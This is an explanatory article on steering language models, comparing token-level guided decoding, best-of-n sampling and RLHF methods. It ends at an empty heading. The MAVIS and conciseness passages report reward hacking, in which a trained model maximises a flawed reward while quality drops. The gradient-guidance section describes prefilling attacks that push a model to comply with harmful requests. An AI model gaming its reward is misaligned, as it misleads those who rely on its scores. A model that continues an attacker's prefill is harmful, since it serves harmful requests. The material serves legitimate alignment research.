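# Token-level guided decoding compared with best-of-n sampling and RLHF

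## How guided decoding, best-of-n and RLHF work, and how they are compared

Token-level guided decoding, best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are three ways of getting better responses from an existing language model. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far, and the software draws one, appends it and repeats. A model trained only to continue text reproduces the flaws of its training data as well as its strengths, so developers steer it toward responses that people like. They usually start from a base model, meaning a frozen model that has normally already been fine-tuned on example answers. The three methods differ in the stage at which they steer the responses.

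RLHF changes the model's weights, while best-of-n and guided decoding leave them unchanged. Best-of-n draws n complete responses and returns the one with the highest score. Guided decoding, or guidance for short, uses a learned score to shift the next-token probabilities at every step.

Best-of-n came out of work on summarization and web question-answering. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) tried it as a simple alternative to reinforcement learning, and the best system in *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) used it. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) introduced guidance by a scorer that looks ahead to the finished text, and applied it to attributes such as formality and rhyme. From 2023, researchers applied the idea to human preferences, for example in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024; first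 posted in 2023).

### The common target

Pushing a model toward better responses requires a numerical measure of quality, which developers usually get from a reward model. They collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, ask people (or another AI) which is better, and train a network to give each complete response a single score. The standard assumption, called the Bradley-Terry model, is that a rater prefers response A to response B with probability 1/(1 + exp(−gap)), where the gap is A's score minus B's. Under this assumption, raters choose A about 73% of the time when its score is one point higher and about 88% of the time when it is two points higher.

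Simply maximizing this score would be a mistake. As Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, the optimum is then a model that puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, and this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Real reward models are imperfect as well, and they are least trustworthy on text unlike anything in their training data. Developers therefore charge the model for moving away from its starting point. Write p(y|x) for the probability that the base model gives response y to prompt x, q(y|x) for the same probability after steering, and r(x, y) for the reward. The objective is to find the q that maximizes

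average reward under q − (1/λ) · KL(q‖p)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log[q(y|x)/p(y|x)] over responses drawn from q. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. At one nat, a typical response from the steered model is about e (2.7) times as likely as it was under the base model. The constant λ sets the exchange rate: at λ = 1 an extra nat of drift has to buy at least one point of reward, and a larger λ makes drift cheaper. Many papers write β for 1/λ.

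This problem has an exact solution:

q*(y|x) = p(y|x) · exp(λ · r(x, y)) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each response's base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and Z(x) is the constant that makes the results add up to one. Researchers call this the tilted distribution. Nobody can compute it directly for a real model because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^470 strings of 100 tokens.

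So the methods approximate the tilted distribution. Korbak and colleagues distinguish choosing a target distribution from reaching it. Fine-tuning searches for weights whose outputs resemble the tilted distribution, while decoding-time methods are meant to produce samples that resemble draws from it. A disappointing result can therefore come from a bad reward or from a bad approximation of the distribution the reward implies.

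Mudgal and colleagues illustrate guidance with the question "Will this paper get accepted?" and a reward for positive sentiment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the base model has only three replies: "Probably not" (probability 50%, reward 0), "Hopefully" (30%, reward 1) and "Probably yes" (20%, reward 2). At λ = 1, the tilted distribution multiplies these probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 7.39, then rescales them to sum to 100%. "Probably not" drops to 18%, "Hopefully" drops slightly to 29%, and "Probably yes" rises to 53%.

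### Changing the weights

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the reinforcement-learning algorithm in the classic form of RLHF. Training starts with a copy of the base model. The copy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores each completed response, and the training code subtracts a penalty of (1/λ) · log[q(y|x)/p(y|x)] from the score. A second network, the value function, estimates how much reward to expect from each point in the response. PPO raises the probability of tokens that led to a better outcome than estimated, lowers it for those that led to a worse one, and limits the size of each update. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty discourages the model from collapsing onto one kind of output and keeps its outputs close to those the reward model saw in training.

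Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, aims at the same target without a separate reward model or a reinforcement-learning loop. Researchers commonly count it as a form of RLHF all the same. The trick is to read the tilted solution backwards. If q is the optimal model for some reward, then that reward must be

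r(x, y) = (1/λ) · log[q(y|x)/p(y|x)] + (1/λ) · log Z(x)

The awkward term Z(x) depends on the prompt alone. Since Bradley-Terry preferences depend only on the gap between two responses to the same prompt, Z(x) cancels. What remains is an ordinary classification loss on preference pairs: for a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, training minimizes

−log σ( (1/λ) · log[q(y⁺|x)/p(y⁺|x)] − (1/λ) · log[q(y⁻|x)/p(y⁻|x)] )

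where σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + exp(−t)). Each update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with the largest weight on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

If a user asked whether the paper will get accepted, a perfectly fine-tuned model's answers would follow the tilted distribution's 18/29/53 split, and it would need only one draw to respond. An actual network only approximates this distribution, because the same weights have to serve every prompt and training covers only some of them.

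### Sampling and selecting

Best-of-n needs no training beyond the reward model. With n = 4, it samples four replies to the question from the base model and keeps the most positive one. "Probably not" is kept only if all four replies are "Probably not", which has a probability of 0.5⁴, or about 6%. "Hopefully" is kept 35% of the time and "Probably yes" 59%.

Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the responses, so doubling every reward, or applying any other increasing function, leaves the choice unchanged. Only n controls how strongly the method favors high-reward responses. As n grows, ordinary best-of-n therefore approaches the top-scoring response rather than the tilted distribution. A variant called soft best-of-n picks one of the draws at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ · reward). Its output converges to the tilted distribution as n grows, according to *Universal Bounds for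 Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026).

Selection from n draws can only move the model so far. A response has to turn up among the draws before anything can select it, so best-of-n can make no response more than n times as likely as it was. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses this ceiling to show that selection magnifies the reward model's error in pairwise win rates at most n-fold. The standard bound on the divergence is tighter than the ceiling alone would give:

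KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is an upper bound, although Stiennon and colleagues, and many after them, had treated it as the exact value. The bound is close to the true value when the base model is unlikely to produce the same response twice in n draws, but it can be far too high when the model has few responses to choose from. In the example, the formula gives 0.64 nats for best-of-4, while the true value is 0.56.

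Beirami and colleagues also derive the ideal win rate of best-of-n against the base model. Suppose n + 1 responses are drawn from the base model, with n used for best-of-n and one kept as the base model's response. Each is equally likely to score highest, so best-of-n wins with probability n/(n + 1) if the reward model is also the judge and there are no ties. Ties lower the win rate.

| n | Upper bound on KL (nats) | Ideal win rate against one base sample |
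|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 10 | 1.40 | 91% |
| 50 | 2.93 | 98% |
| 128 | 3.86 | 99% |

The logarithm makes extra pressure expensive. Once n is large, each further nat under the formula takes nearly three times as many samples.

### Guiding each token

Guidance tries to get the effect of selection while writing a single response. The sampling rule resembles the tilted formula, applied to one token z at a time:

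q(z | x, text so far) ∝ p(z | x, text so far) · exp(λ · V(x, text so far + z))

V is the prefix scorer, a network that rates an unfinished response, and λ is now the guidance strength. The constant that makes the probabilities add up to one is now practical to compute, because the sum runs over the vocabulary instead of all possible responses. Implementations often shorten this sum further. For example, Yang and Klein scored only the base model's 200 most likely tokens at each step.

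Yang and Klein's version handled yes-or-no attributes. A small classifier reads a prefix and estimates the probability that the *finished* text will have the attribute, and the software multiplies the base model's token probabilities by that estimate. By Bayes' rule, a perfect classifier would make this exactly equivalent to sampling from the base model and discarding every text that lacks the attribute. To train the classifier, Yang and Klein cut each training text at every point and gave every piece the label of the whole text, so the classifier learned to predict the attribute from unfinished text. In one couplet, the tenth syllable had to rhyme with "fear", and the system wrote "pretty" before "clear", which put the rhyme in the right place.

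For a graded reward, Mudgal and colleagues define V as a value function, which gives the average reward of the finished response if the base model continues from a given prefix. They train it in two ways. The first has the base model finish many responses and trains V to predict, from each prefix, the reward its response received. The second trains V so that the value of a prefix matches the average value of its possible next tokens, weighted by the base model's probabilities, and uses the actual reward only at the end of the response.

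How V is trained matters because an ordinary reward model is trained only on complete responses. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that such a model can give an unfinished response any score without affecting its training loss. In an extreme case, it scores every unfinished response zero, and the guided model then writes almost exactly what the base model would have.

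In the paper example, "Hopefully" has a value of 1 and "Probably" has a value of 0.57, because "not" follows "Probably" five times in seven. At λ = 1, guidance cuts the chance of opening with "Probably" from 70% to 60%. If the model still picks "Probably", guidance at the next step raises the chance of "yes" from 29% to 75%. The final probabilities are 15% for "Probably not", 40% for "Hopefully" and 45% for "Probably yes".

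This differs from the tilted distribution even though the prefix scores in the example are perfect. The tilted distribution *raises* the chance of "Probably" slightly, to 71%, because it is the only way to reach the best reply. Averaging the rewards undervalues a risky opening. To match the tilted distribution exactly, V would have to be a soft value, computed by averaging exp(λ · reward) over the possible endings, taking the logarithm and dividing by λ. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their token-by-token objective is more restrictive than the whole-response objective behind PPO and DPO. The KL-penalized objective and its soft values remain common starting points for research, according to *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026), although some recent work disputes using KL as the penalty.

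A prefix scorer can also be used in a compromise between token-level guidance and best-of-n, which Mudgal and colleagues call blockwise decoding. The base model generates several short continuations, the software keeps the one with the highest prefix score, and the process repeats from there until the response is complete. Blockwise decoding uses the same scorer as token-level guidance but doesn't change any token probabilities.

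### Four measures

Experiments comparing these methods report some combination of mean reward, win rate, KL divergence and compute per response. The first three have the following values in the invented example.

| Method | Mean reward | Win rate against base | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.70 | 50% | 0 |
| Ideal fine-tuning, λ = 1 | 1.35 | 71% | 0.32 |
| Best-of-4 | 1.53 | 77% | 0.56 |
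| Guidance, λ = 1 | 1.30 | 70% | 0.30 |

Mean reward is the average score over a set of test prompts. Its scale is arbitrary, so authors often normalize it to the base model's score. The methods usually optimize this same score, and they can raise it without improving the responses.

Win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one method's response to another's. Beirami and colleagues count a tie as half a win. The judge may be a person, a reward model or a larger language model, and the choice can change the win rate a lot. If the judge is the same reward model that picked the best of the 64 samples, best-of-64 should beat a single base sample up to 98.5% of the time. When Nakano and colleagues used human judges in 2021, the judges preferred best-of-64 answers to the base model's answers 68% of the time. Win rate also depends on the opponent, since some papers compare each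 method with the base model and others compare two methods directly. If two methods each beat the base model 70% of the time, one may still beat the other much more than half the time.

KL divergence measures how far a method moves from the base model to achieve its gains. The usual argument for measuring it is that a model that stays near the base model keeps abilities the reward does not measure. For a fine-tuned or guided model, researchers can estimate it by sampling responses and averaging the log-ratio of their probabilities under that model and the base model. For best-of-n, they normally use the bound above, which tends to overstate the divergence.

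The table does not rank the methods, because each is at a different distance from the base model. To compare them, researchers vary the guidance strength, the KL penalty or n, plot reward or win rate against KL, and see which method's curve is highest. The tilted distribution has the highest mean reward possible at any given KL. In the example, it would reach 1.55 at 0.56 nats, only 0.02 above best-of-4. Guidance falls short of the optimum by a similar margin at 0.30 nats. With perfect scorers and perfect training, the three methods therefore perform almost equally well here, and any large gap in a real experiment has to come from how well each method learns or searches.

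The fourth measure, compute per response, covers what KL leaves out: the number of arithmetic operations, or the time, needed to answer one query. A fine-tuned model writes one response. Best-of-n writes n responses and scores each one, while guided decoding writes one but runs the prefix scorer throughout. Training takes additional compute, once per model, and the amount can be large. Stiennon and colleagues used about 320 GPU-days for the reinforcement-learning stage of a model with 6.7 billion parameters.

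Which method looks best depends largely on how much weight a researcher gives each of these measures, and researchers hold three main positions. Advocates of guided decoding argue that it matches RLHF without retraining and lets the user change the reward or the base model. Others regard best-of-n as the baseline to beat because it is trivial to implement and does remarkably well at a given KL. Defenders of fine-tuning answer that the training is worthwhile because every later query then needs only one pass through a single model.

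## The case that token-level guidance matches RLHF without retraining

The argument for guidance is that it avoids a difficulty in PPO, which trains the model and its value function together. Each PPO update changes the model, which changes what the value function must predict, and the value function's errors distort the next update. Guidance trains only the value function. Because the base model stays fixed, so does the quantity to predict. The decoding rule then uses the trained value function to produce higher-scoring outputs without updating the model's weights.

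Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) develop this argument at length in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*. They note that PPO tends to earn less reward than best-of-n and suspect three causes: a value function is hard to learn while the model keeps changing, errors in that function make the model's updates noisy, and actor-critic methods, the family that includes PPO, work poorly under constraints such as staying close to the base model. Their remedy assumes that the base model needs only a small change, so a prefix's value under the base model remains a good guide to its value under the steered model.

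Han and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and it applies only to PPO. It can't explain an advantage over DPO, which trains no value function. Their experience with PPO fits the hypothesis. On a dialogue task, they tried three public implementations and more than 20 hyperparameter settings, and training was still unstable. When they trained PPO on three rewards at once, the model switched between favoring one and another, reached a reasonable balance midway, and ended up neglecting one. These results show that PPO is hard to tune, but not how well a better-tuned PPO would do.

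### Value Augmented Sampling against PPO and DPO

Value Augmented Sampling, like the method of Mudgal and colleagues, trains its value function on scored responses from the base model. It computes the training targets with TD(λ), where λ is a mixing constant unrelated to guidance strength. When λ is 1, the target for each prefix is the score the full response received, which is noisy because the same prefix could have ended in many ways. When λ is 0, the target is the value function's own prediction one token later, which is steadier but inherits the value function's errors. Han and colleagues used 0.95 for summarization and dialogue, and found that 0 gave slightly lower rewards.

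Scoring every possible next token would mean running the value network once for each of about 32,000 tokens. Like FUDGE, the method scores only the k tokens most likely under the base model, with k = 20 in the main comparisons. It gives every other token the average of those k scores. Without this average, a token could gain or lose probability merely because it wasn't scored, and removing the average lowered rewards considerably. At one fixed guidance strength, k = 10 and k = 20 gave higher rewards than k = 100 and k = 200, possibly because a small k keeps the output closer to the base model.

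Han and colleagues used 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models that they had first fine-tuned on example responses. For summarization, they used SEAHORSE, a dataset of 96,000 summaries with human ratings, and separately tested attribution (whether the article supports everything in the summary), coverage of the main ideas, and conciseness. For dialogue, they used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dataset of about 161,000 conversations, each with a preferred and a rejected reply. GPT-4 judged pairs of responses. The table gives the guided model's win rate against each opponent, with the summarization figures averaged over the three qualities.

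| Opponent | Summarization | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 75.0% | 80.3% |
| PPO | 60.1% | 66.9% |
| PPO with tree search | 57.0% | – |
| DPO | – | 65.3% |
| FUDGE | 59.7% | 65.0% |
| Best-of-128 | 49.1% | 54.3% |

If these numbers hold up, guidance outperforms RLHF. It wins three in five comparisons against PPO on summarization and about two in three against PPO and DPO on dialogue. It also roughly matches best-of-128 with at most a sixth of the computation, by Han and colleagues' estimate. The DPO figure is the least certain because it comes from the paper's chart, while the text gives 55%, and it varied by about four points between training runs. The PPO figure for dialogue comes from the best of the unstable runs, so the PPO model may have been weak.

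The FUDGE result for dialogue shows how much guidance depends on how the value function is trained. FUDGE normally learns a yes-or-no attribute, so Han and colleagues built a version that predicts the reward. It differed from their own method only in setting the TD constant to 1 instead of 0.95, yet it lost to that method 65% of the time, about as often as DPO did. Changing the training target therefore mattered about as much as switching from DPO to guidance. Increasing the training set from 32,000 to 96,000 examples also helped, reducing the value function's squared error from 0.85 to 0.68 and raising the guided model's average reward from 0.29 to 0.41.

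Guidance had a higher reward than PPO at any given KL on attribution and main ideas. On conciseness, PPO had the higher reward, but GPT-4 preferred the guided model's summaries 56.2% of the time. Han and colleagues call this reward hacking by PPO. But PPO may simply have produced the short summaries it was trained for and lost on other qualities, since their instructions asked GPT-4 which output was better overall and never mentioned conciseness. Either way, the reward that PPO maximized was a poor measure of overall quality, and guidance lost less quality by optimizing it.

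Guidance also seemed to preserve or improve abilities outside the training task. On MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions on subjects from mathematics to the humanities, the base model scored 3.38, DPO 3.91 and the guided model 4.29, although the value function was trained only on HH dialogue. On multiple-choice medical questions, which are unrelated to the preferences in HH, the base model answered 33.8% correctly, the guided model 31.1% and DPO 25.9%. For this test Han and colleagues chose versions of DPO and guidance with the same win rate on HH, so guidance's smaller loss doesn't come from weaker steering. However, the base model was already weak on these questions, since guessing among four answers gives 25%.

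### Using a reward model as the prefix scorer

Value Augmented Sampling needs a large set of scored responses from the base model before training can begin. *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) avoids this step by using an ordinary reward model to score prefixes. At each step, the method appends each of the 10 most likely next tokens to the text so far and runs the reward model on the result. It adds a multiple of this score to the base model's score for the token and picks the token with the highest total. The paper's motivation is again that PPO is unstable and resource-intensive, and that developers have to repeat it whenever the reward changes.

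Khanov and colleagues tested ARGS on HH with a fine-tuned LLaMA 7B. ARGS earned an average reward 19.56% higher than greedy decoding, which always takes the base model's most likely token. The same reward model guided the text and scored it, so an increase was almost guaranteed. GPT-4's ratings are more independent evidence. On 300 prompts, it rated ARGS as better than greedy decoding or tied with it 64.33% of the time, but two equally good methods would also score above 50%, because ties count as successes. The comparison also didn't test ARGS against RLHF. Carleton, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *MAVIS*, credit ARGS with outperforming fine-tuning on models of one to two billion parameters, but point out that its reward model doesn't properly account for how the base model is likely to continue.

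This is the weakness that Rashid and colleagues identified: training on complete responses leaves the scores of unfinished ones undetermined. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, remove it by changing the form of the reward model. Theirs is itself a language model, and the reward of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities that this model gives to the response's tokens:

r(x, y) = Σ log π_r(next token | x, text so far)

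Every token now has a score of its own. Training uses the usual preference pairs and the usual Bradley-Terry loss, which pushes the sum for the preferred response above the sum for the rejected one. The result is the DPO loss with the base model's probabilities taken out. During generation, GenARM multiplies the two models' predictions:

q(z | x, text so far) ∝ p(z | x, text so far) · π_r(z | x, text so far)^λ

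Because π_r is a language model, a single pass through it scores all the possible next tokens, whereas ARGS scores each candidate separately. Han and colleagues also tried to score the whole vocabulary at once, by adding an output layer with one value per token. This did worse than their slower method, apparently because training included too few examples of rare tokens to learn reliable values for them.

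Xu and colleagues prove that restricting the reward to this form loses no generality. Any reward function can be written as log-probabilities plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels just as Z(x) does in DPO. But the proof applies to whole responses, and GenARM chooses one token at a time. In the paper-acceptance example, a perfectly trained GenARM at λ = 1 would answer "Probably yes" 66% of the time and "Hopefully" 12%, compared with 53% and 29% under the tilted distribution. It gives "Probably" too much weight because π_r adds up the rewards of both replies that begin with that word, regardless of how likely the base model is to write either.

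Xu and colleagues found that GenARM clearly outperformed earlier decoding-time methods and matched DPO. They also used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to steer a 70-billion-parameter base model without the expense of fine-tuning it. DPO and GenARM learn from the same kind of preference data through nearly the same loss, so if decoding-time guidance can replace a weight update, the two should perform about equally well.

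### Several rewards at once

Developers often want more than one quality from a model, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and users differ in how they would trade these off. Fine-tuning a model for every possible trade-off is impractical, so guidance should have its greatest advantage here. Carleton and colleagues tested this in 2026 with a method called MAVIS. They train one small value function per objective, starting from TinyLlama, a model with about 1.1 billion parameters. At decoding time, the user chooses a weight for each objective, and the software uses the weighted sum of the values to adjust the predictions of a base model with 7 or 13 billion parameters.

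MAVIS also addresses the tendency of average values to underrate a risky opening. It trains value functions in rounds. The first value function describes the base model and guides it. Responses from the guided model then train the next value function, which gives more credit to good endings that were originally rare. Carleton and colleagues prove that each round improves the guided model in an idealized setting with exact value functions, endless sequences and discounted rewards.

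These rounds partly bring back the problem raised in the instability argument, because the value function must again describe a changing model. However, there are at most four rounds, and each new model comes from a formula rather than gradient descent. Learning a value function is evidently difficult even by itself. Carleton and colleagues distrust TD(λ) because training a network on its own predictions can be unstable, so they sample several continuations from each prefix and use the average reward as the target.

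The paper's most direct comparison is between MAVIS and PPO on one objective at a time, using HH and a summarization dataset. Each result is an average over three responses to each of 100 test prompts.

| Base model and objective | Reward, MAVIS | Reward, PPO | KL, MAVIS | KL, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, helpfulness | 2.31 | 2.10 | 18.6 | 17.8 |
| 7B, harmlessness | 2.66 | 2.46 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
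| 7B, humor | 2.38 | 2.36 | 3.8 | 10.4 |
| 7B, summary quality | 1.75 | 1.59 | 9.7 | 7.9 |
| 7B, faithfulness | −0.35 | −0.54 | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| 13B, helpfulness | 2.54 | 2.45 | 24.1 | 24.2 |
| 13B, harmlessness | 2.77 | 2.76 | 11.3 | 11.4 |
| 13B, humor | 2.47 | 2.48 | 9.2 | 12.1 |
| 13B, summary quality | 1.63 | 1.56 | 10.6 | 10.2 |
| 13B, faithfulness | −0.30 | −0.27 | 3.1 | 5.7 |

MAVIS has a higher reward than PPO in eight of the ten rows, and in four of those it also has a lower KL. PPO never has both the higher reward and the lower KL. Some of MAVIS's reward leads are tiny, such as 0.01 for harmlessness at 13B, and the larger ones are mostly at 7B.

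This evidence is weaker because Carleton and colleagues added training rounds until MAVIS had a higher average reward *on the test prompts* than the baselines, at a similar or lower KL. Its lead in the table is therefore partly a result of when they stopped. The table still shows that small value functions can raise a much larger model's reward to the level PPO reaches, but not that they would do so with a training budget fixed in advance.

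Carleton and colleagues compared MAVIS with four baselines across the whole range of trade-offs between two objectives. The first was a set of PPO models, each trained separately for one weighting of the objectives. Two others combine single-objective PPO models, with Rewarded Soups averaging their parameters and MOD combining their predictions. The fourth, MOODPO, is an online version of DPO that is given the desired weighting in the prompt. MAVIS matched or exceeded the separate PPO models and clearly beat Rewarded Soups and MOD. MOODPO sometimes reached equal or better rewards, but it responded poorly to changes in the requested weighting.

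The rewards in these comparisons are the ones that MAVIS optimizes. Carleton and colleagues also had a larger model, Qwen 2.5 72B, judge responses generated with equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness. MAVIS won 56.5% to 67.5% of comparisons with Rewarded Soups and MOD. Against MOODPO, it won 62% with the 13B base model but only 35.5% with the 7B one, where fine-tuning clearly did better. Carleton and colleagues argue that MOODPO matches MAVIS at only one point on the 7B trade-off curve and would do worse for users who want a different balance. That supports guidance as the more flexible method, though a developer who needs only one balance has little use for the flexibility.

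MAVIS was more closely matched with *PARM* (2025), another guided method. PARM replaces GenARM's separate reward models for each objective with a single model, whose parameters, according to *UniARM* (2026), shift with the weights the user gives the objectives. When each method aimed at one objective alone, MAVIS achieved 36% more helpfulness reward and 22% more harmlessness reward than PARM. At equal weights, however, the judge preferred MAVIS only 52% of the time.

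Token-level guidance avoids retraining, but it still needs initial training. For the two summarization objectives at 13B, PPO took just under 17 GPU-hours and MAVIS took about 19.3, including the time to generate its data. Guidance saves on later training runs because one pair of value functions covers every weighting of the two objectives, and the responses from the first round can be reused for a new reward.

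### Gradients from the reward model

In all these methods the prefix scorer reweights tokens that the base model already proposes, so there may be little to reweight if good continuations are very unlikely under the base model. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) uses the reward model to propose new tokens. The method measures the entropy of the base model's predictions, which is high when many next tokens are plausible. When the entropy exceeds a threshold, it computes the gradient of the reward with respect to the token at that position, which estimates how much each alternative token would raise the reward. It inserts the most promising one, and the base model continues from there until the next point of high entropy. After a few attempts at the same segment, the method keeps the version with the highest reward.

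The method therefore combines token-level intervention with blockwise selection. At a typical threshold, the tokens it inserted made up only about 10% of each response to a set of harmful prompts.

Lin and Zhang used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the base model. They measured how often the model complies with harmful requests under a prefilling attack, in which the attacker writes the start of a compliant answer and the model continues it. They also measured refusals of harmless requests, helpfulness on HH as scored by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and accuracy on two question sets, ARC-Challenge and MMLU-Pro.

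| Method | Attack success | Wrongful refusals | Helpfulness | ARC-Challenge | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 54.0% | 6.0% | 8.03 | 84.0% | 44.1% |
| ARGS | 43.1% | 4.0% | 8.12 | 92.0% | 51.4% |
| Best-of-64 | 34.3% | 0.4% | 8.67 | 92.8% | 52.5% |
| Gradient guidance | 26.2% | 3.6% | 8.75 | 94.3% | 54.0% |

Gradient guidance beats best-of-64 on every measure except wrongful refusals, but only the safety gain is large. When Lin and Zhang removed the gradient but kept selecting segments, attack success rose from 26% to 38%, while MMLU-Pro accuracy fell by only about one point. So the gradient seems to matter most when an attacker has made a good answer unlikely. With a 3-billion-parameter base model and a weaker reward model, the method tied with best-of-64 on helpfulness and ARC-Challenge, and attack success stayed high at 59.4%, compared with 65.9% for best-of-64.

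On MMLU-Pro, drawing more samples for best-of-n kept raising the reward, but accuracy peaked and then declined. With gradient guidance, accuracy rose steadily as Lin and Zhang allowed more attempts per segment, up to eight. They suggest that gradient guidance has fewer chances to find text that the reward model overrates because it chooses among only a handful of segments. Gradient guidance was about four times as fast as best-of-64 on ARC-Challenge, though somewhat slower on HH, where responses are short.

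This evidence bears only indirectly on the claim that guidance matches RLHF. The study has no PPO or DPO baseline, and the base model's developer had already instruction-tuned it, so the gains come on top of fine-tuning. ARGS, the simplest form of guidance, trailed best-of-64 on all five measures with the 8B model and took longer on two of the three benchmarks that Lin and Zhang timed.

### What a frozen base model makes possible

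Even if guidance only tied RLHF on quality, it would have practical advantages, such as letting the user change its strength for every query. Han and colleagues trained value functions for formality and brevity, and found that average response length fell steadily as they increased the guidance strength λ. The same prompts produced chatty answers when the formality setting was low and textbook prose when it was high. PPO fixes the strength during training, so changing it requires another training run.

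A second advantage is that rewards can be combined after training. The value function of Han and colleagues is an average of future rewards, so the value of a weighted sum of rewards is the weighted sum of their values. Separately trained value functions can therefore be mixed in any proportion with no error beyond that of the functions themselves. On the three summarization qualities with equal weights, the mixture outperformed both Rewarded Soups and a PPO model trained on the sum of the rewards. The soft values that would reproduce the tilted distribution exactly don't add up in this way, because each involves the logarithm of an average, so a designer has to give up either exact combination or exact steering. The improved values that MAVIS learns don't add up either, so summing them is an approximation.

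Guidance can also steer a model whose weights are unavailable, if its owner reveals some token probabilities. Han and colleagues showed this in 2024 with GPT-3.5, using it to turn home-search requests into calls to a property-search tool. They collected 8,000 queries with GPT-3.5's responses, labeled each response a success or a failure, and trained a 1-billion-parameter value function on the labels. At each step, OpenAI's interface supplied the five most likely tokens, and the software chose the one with the best combination of probability and value. With one worked example in the prompt, guidance raised the success rate from 62.8% to 84.5%. Without the example, it raised the rate from 17.4% to 27.9%, still far below the 62.8% achieved with the example alone, so guidance did not replace good prompting in this test.

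These advantages matter much less in a comparison with best-of-n. Han and colleagues acknowledge that best-of-n can also work through an API, combine rewards at inference time and, in principle, adjust how strongly it steers the output. It needs even less access to the model, because it uses only finished responses and no token probabilities. They object to best-of-n because it requires too much computation.

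## The case that best-of-n is the baseline to beat

Leaving compute aside, best-of-n has an advantage over guidance because it scores finished responses, so it can use the reward model directly. Guidance has to choose tokens based on a prediction of the final score, and errors in that prediction directly affect which tokens it chooses.

Best-of-n also chooses among ordinary samples from the base model, so a scoring error can make it pick the wrong candidate but can't change what the model writes. Under guidance, a token that the prefix scorer overrates can lead the model into text it would hardly ever write by itself. Best-of-n also needs very little setup. A developer who gets a better reward model can use it for best-of-n the same day, whereas a learned value function or a fine-tuned model needs new training.

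Some of the best evidence for this view comes from researchers proposing a rival method. Mudgal and colleagues tested their prefix scorers, both token-level and blockwise, against best-of-n and three kinds of fine-tuning. Best-of-n came first or tied for first on all three rewards they used.

### Length as the reward

The experiments used PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, as the base model and as the starting point for the prefix scorers. The fine-tuned baselines were PPO, DPO and identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO with extra regularization to keep the model from degenerating. Mudgal and colleagues ran DPO and IPO online, meaning that the model being trained wrote two responses to each prompt and the one with the higher reward counted as preferred. DPO and IPO therefore used the same reward signal as the other methods instead of a fixed set of preference pairs. The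 researchers concentrated on KL values below 10 nats because models show clear signs of overfitting beyond that.

In the first test, the models continued Reddit conversations and the reward was the length of the response. Software can measure length exactly, so the test involves no reward-model error, though longer responses aren't useful in themselves. Token-level guidance produced longer responses at a given KL than PPO, DPO or IPO. Best-of-n and blockwise selection with one of the two prefix scorers tied for the best tradeoff between length and KL.

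Blockwise selection among six continuations at a time gave about the same length and KL as best-of-50, with far fewer samples. The KL formula limits each choice among six to log 6 − 5/6, or 0.96 nats, so a response built from three such choices has a KL of up to 2.9 nats, the same as best-of-50. Three choices can make a response up to 6³ = 216 times as likely as before, and they require only 18 short continuations. The user can also start reading after the first block, while best-of-n can't show anything until all the candidates are complete.

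The result depended on the scorer's training method. The successful scorer, CD-Q, learned mainly from the values of possible next tokens. CD-FUDGE, which learned only from final rewards, did much worse in blockwise selection. Mudgal and colleagues suspect that noise caused the difference, because CD-FUDGE's predictions were much noisier than CD-Q's when both scorers predicted the length of finished responses.

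Length is probably an unusually easy target for guidance because, unlike helpfulness, it can be controlled through a single token. A response ends when the model produces a special end token, so a prefix scorer can make responses much longer by making that token less likely.

### Helpfulness and summaries

For the second test, Mudgal and colleagues trained a reward model on the HH preference data and used it to train the prefix scorers and the fine-tuned models. A larger model, PaLM 2-L, then compared each method's responses with the base model's. Token-level guidance improved only a little on the fine-tuned baselines. Blockwise selection improved on them substantially with either scorer, and blockwise CD-Q had far higher win rates than PPO and IPO at the same KL. But neither scorer matched best-of-n.

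The third test, on summaries of Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, compared only blockwise selection, IPO and best-of-n. From best to worst, the order was again best-of-n, blockwise selection and IPO.

The judge in these two tests was not the reward model that best-of-n used to choose responses, so best-of-n's lead doesn't simply come from optimizing the judge's score. Longer responses may have contributed to the lead, though. In a further experiment with blockwise CD-FUDGE, selecting for helpfulness and harmlessness also made the responses longer, and the win rate fell when the researchers added a penalty to hold length constant.

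Other researchers had already seen best-of-n outperform PPO at a given KL, including Rafailov et al. and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (in a 2023 study of overoptimization). The summarization results of Han et al. also suggest that best-of-n is a strong baseline, since best-of-128 was the only competing method that their guided model didn't beat.

### Why the prefix scorer falls short

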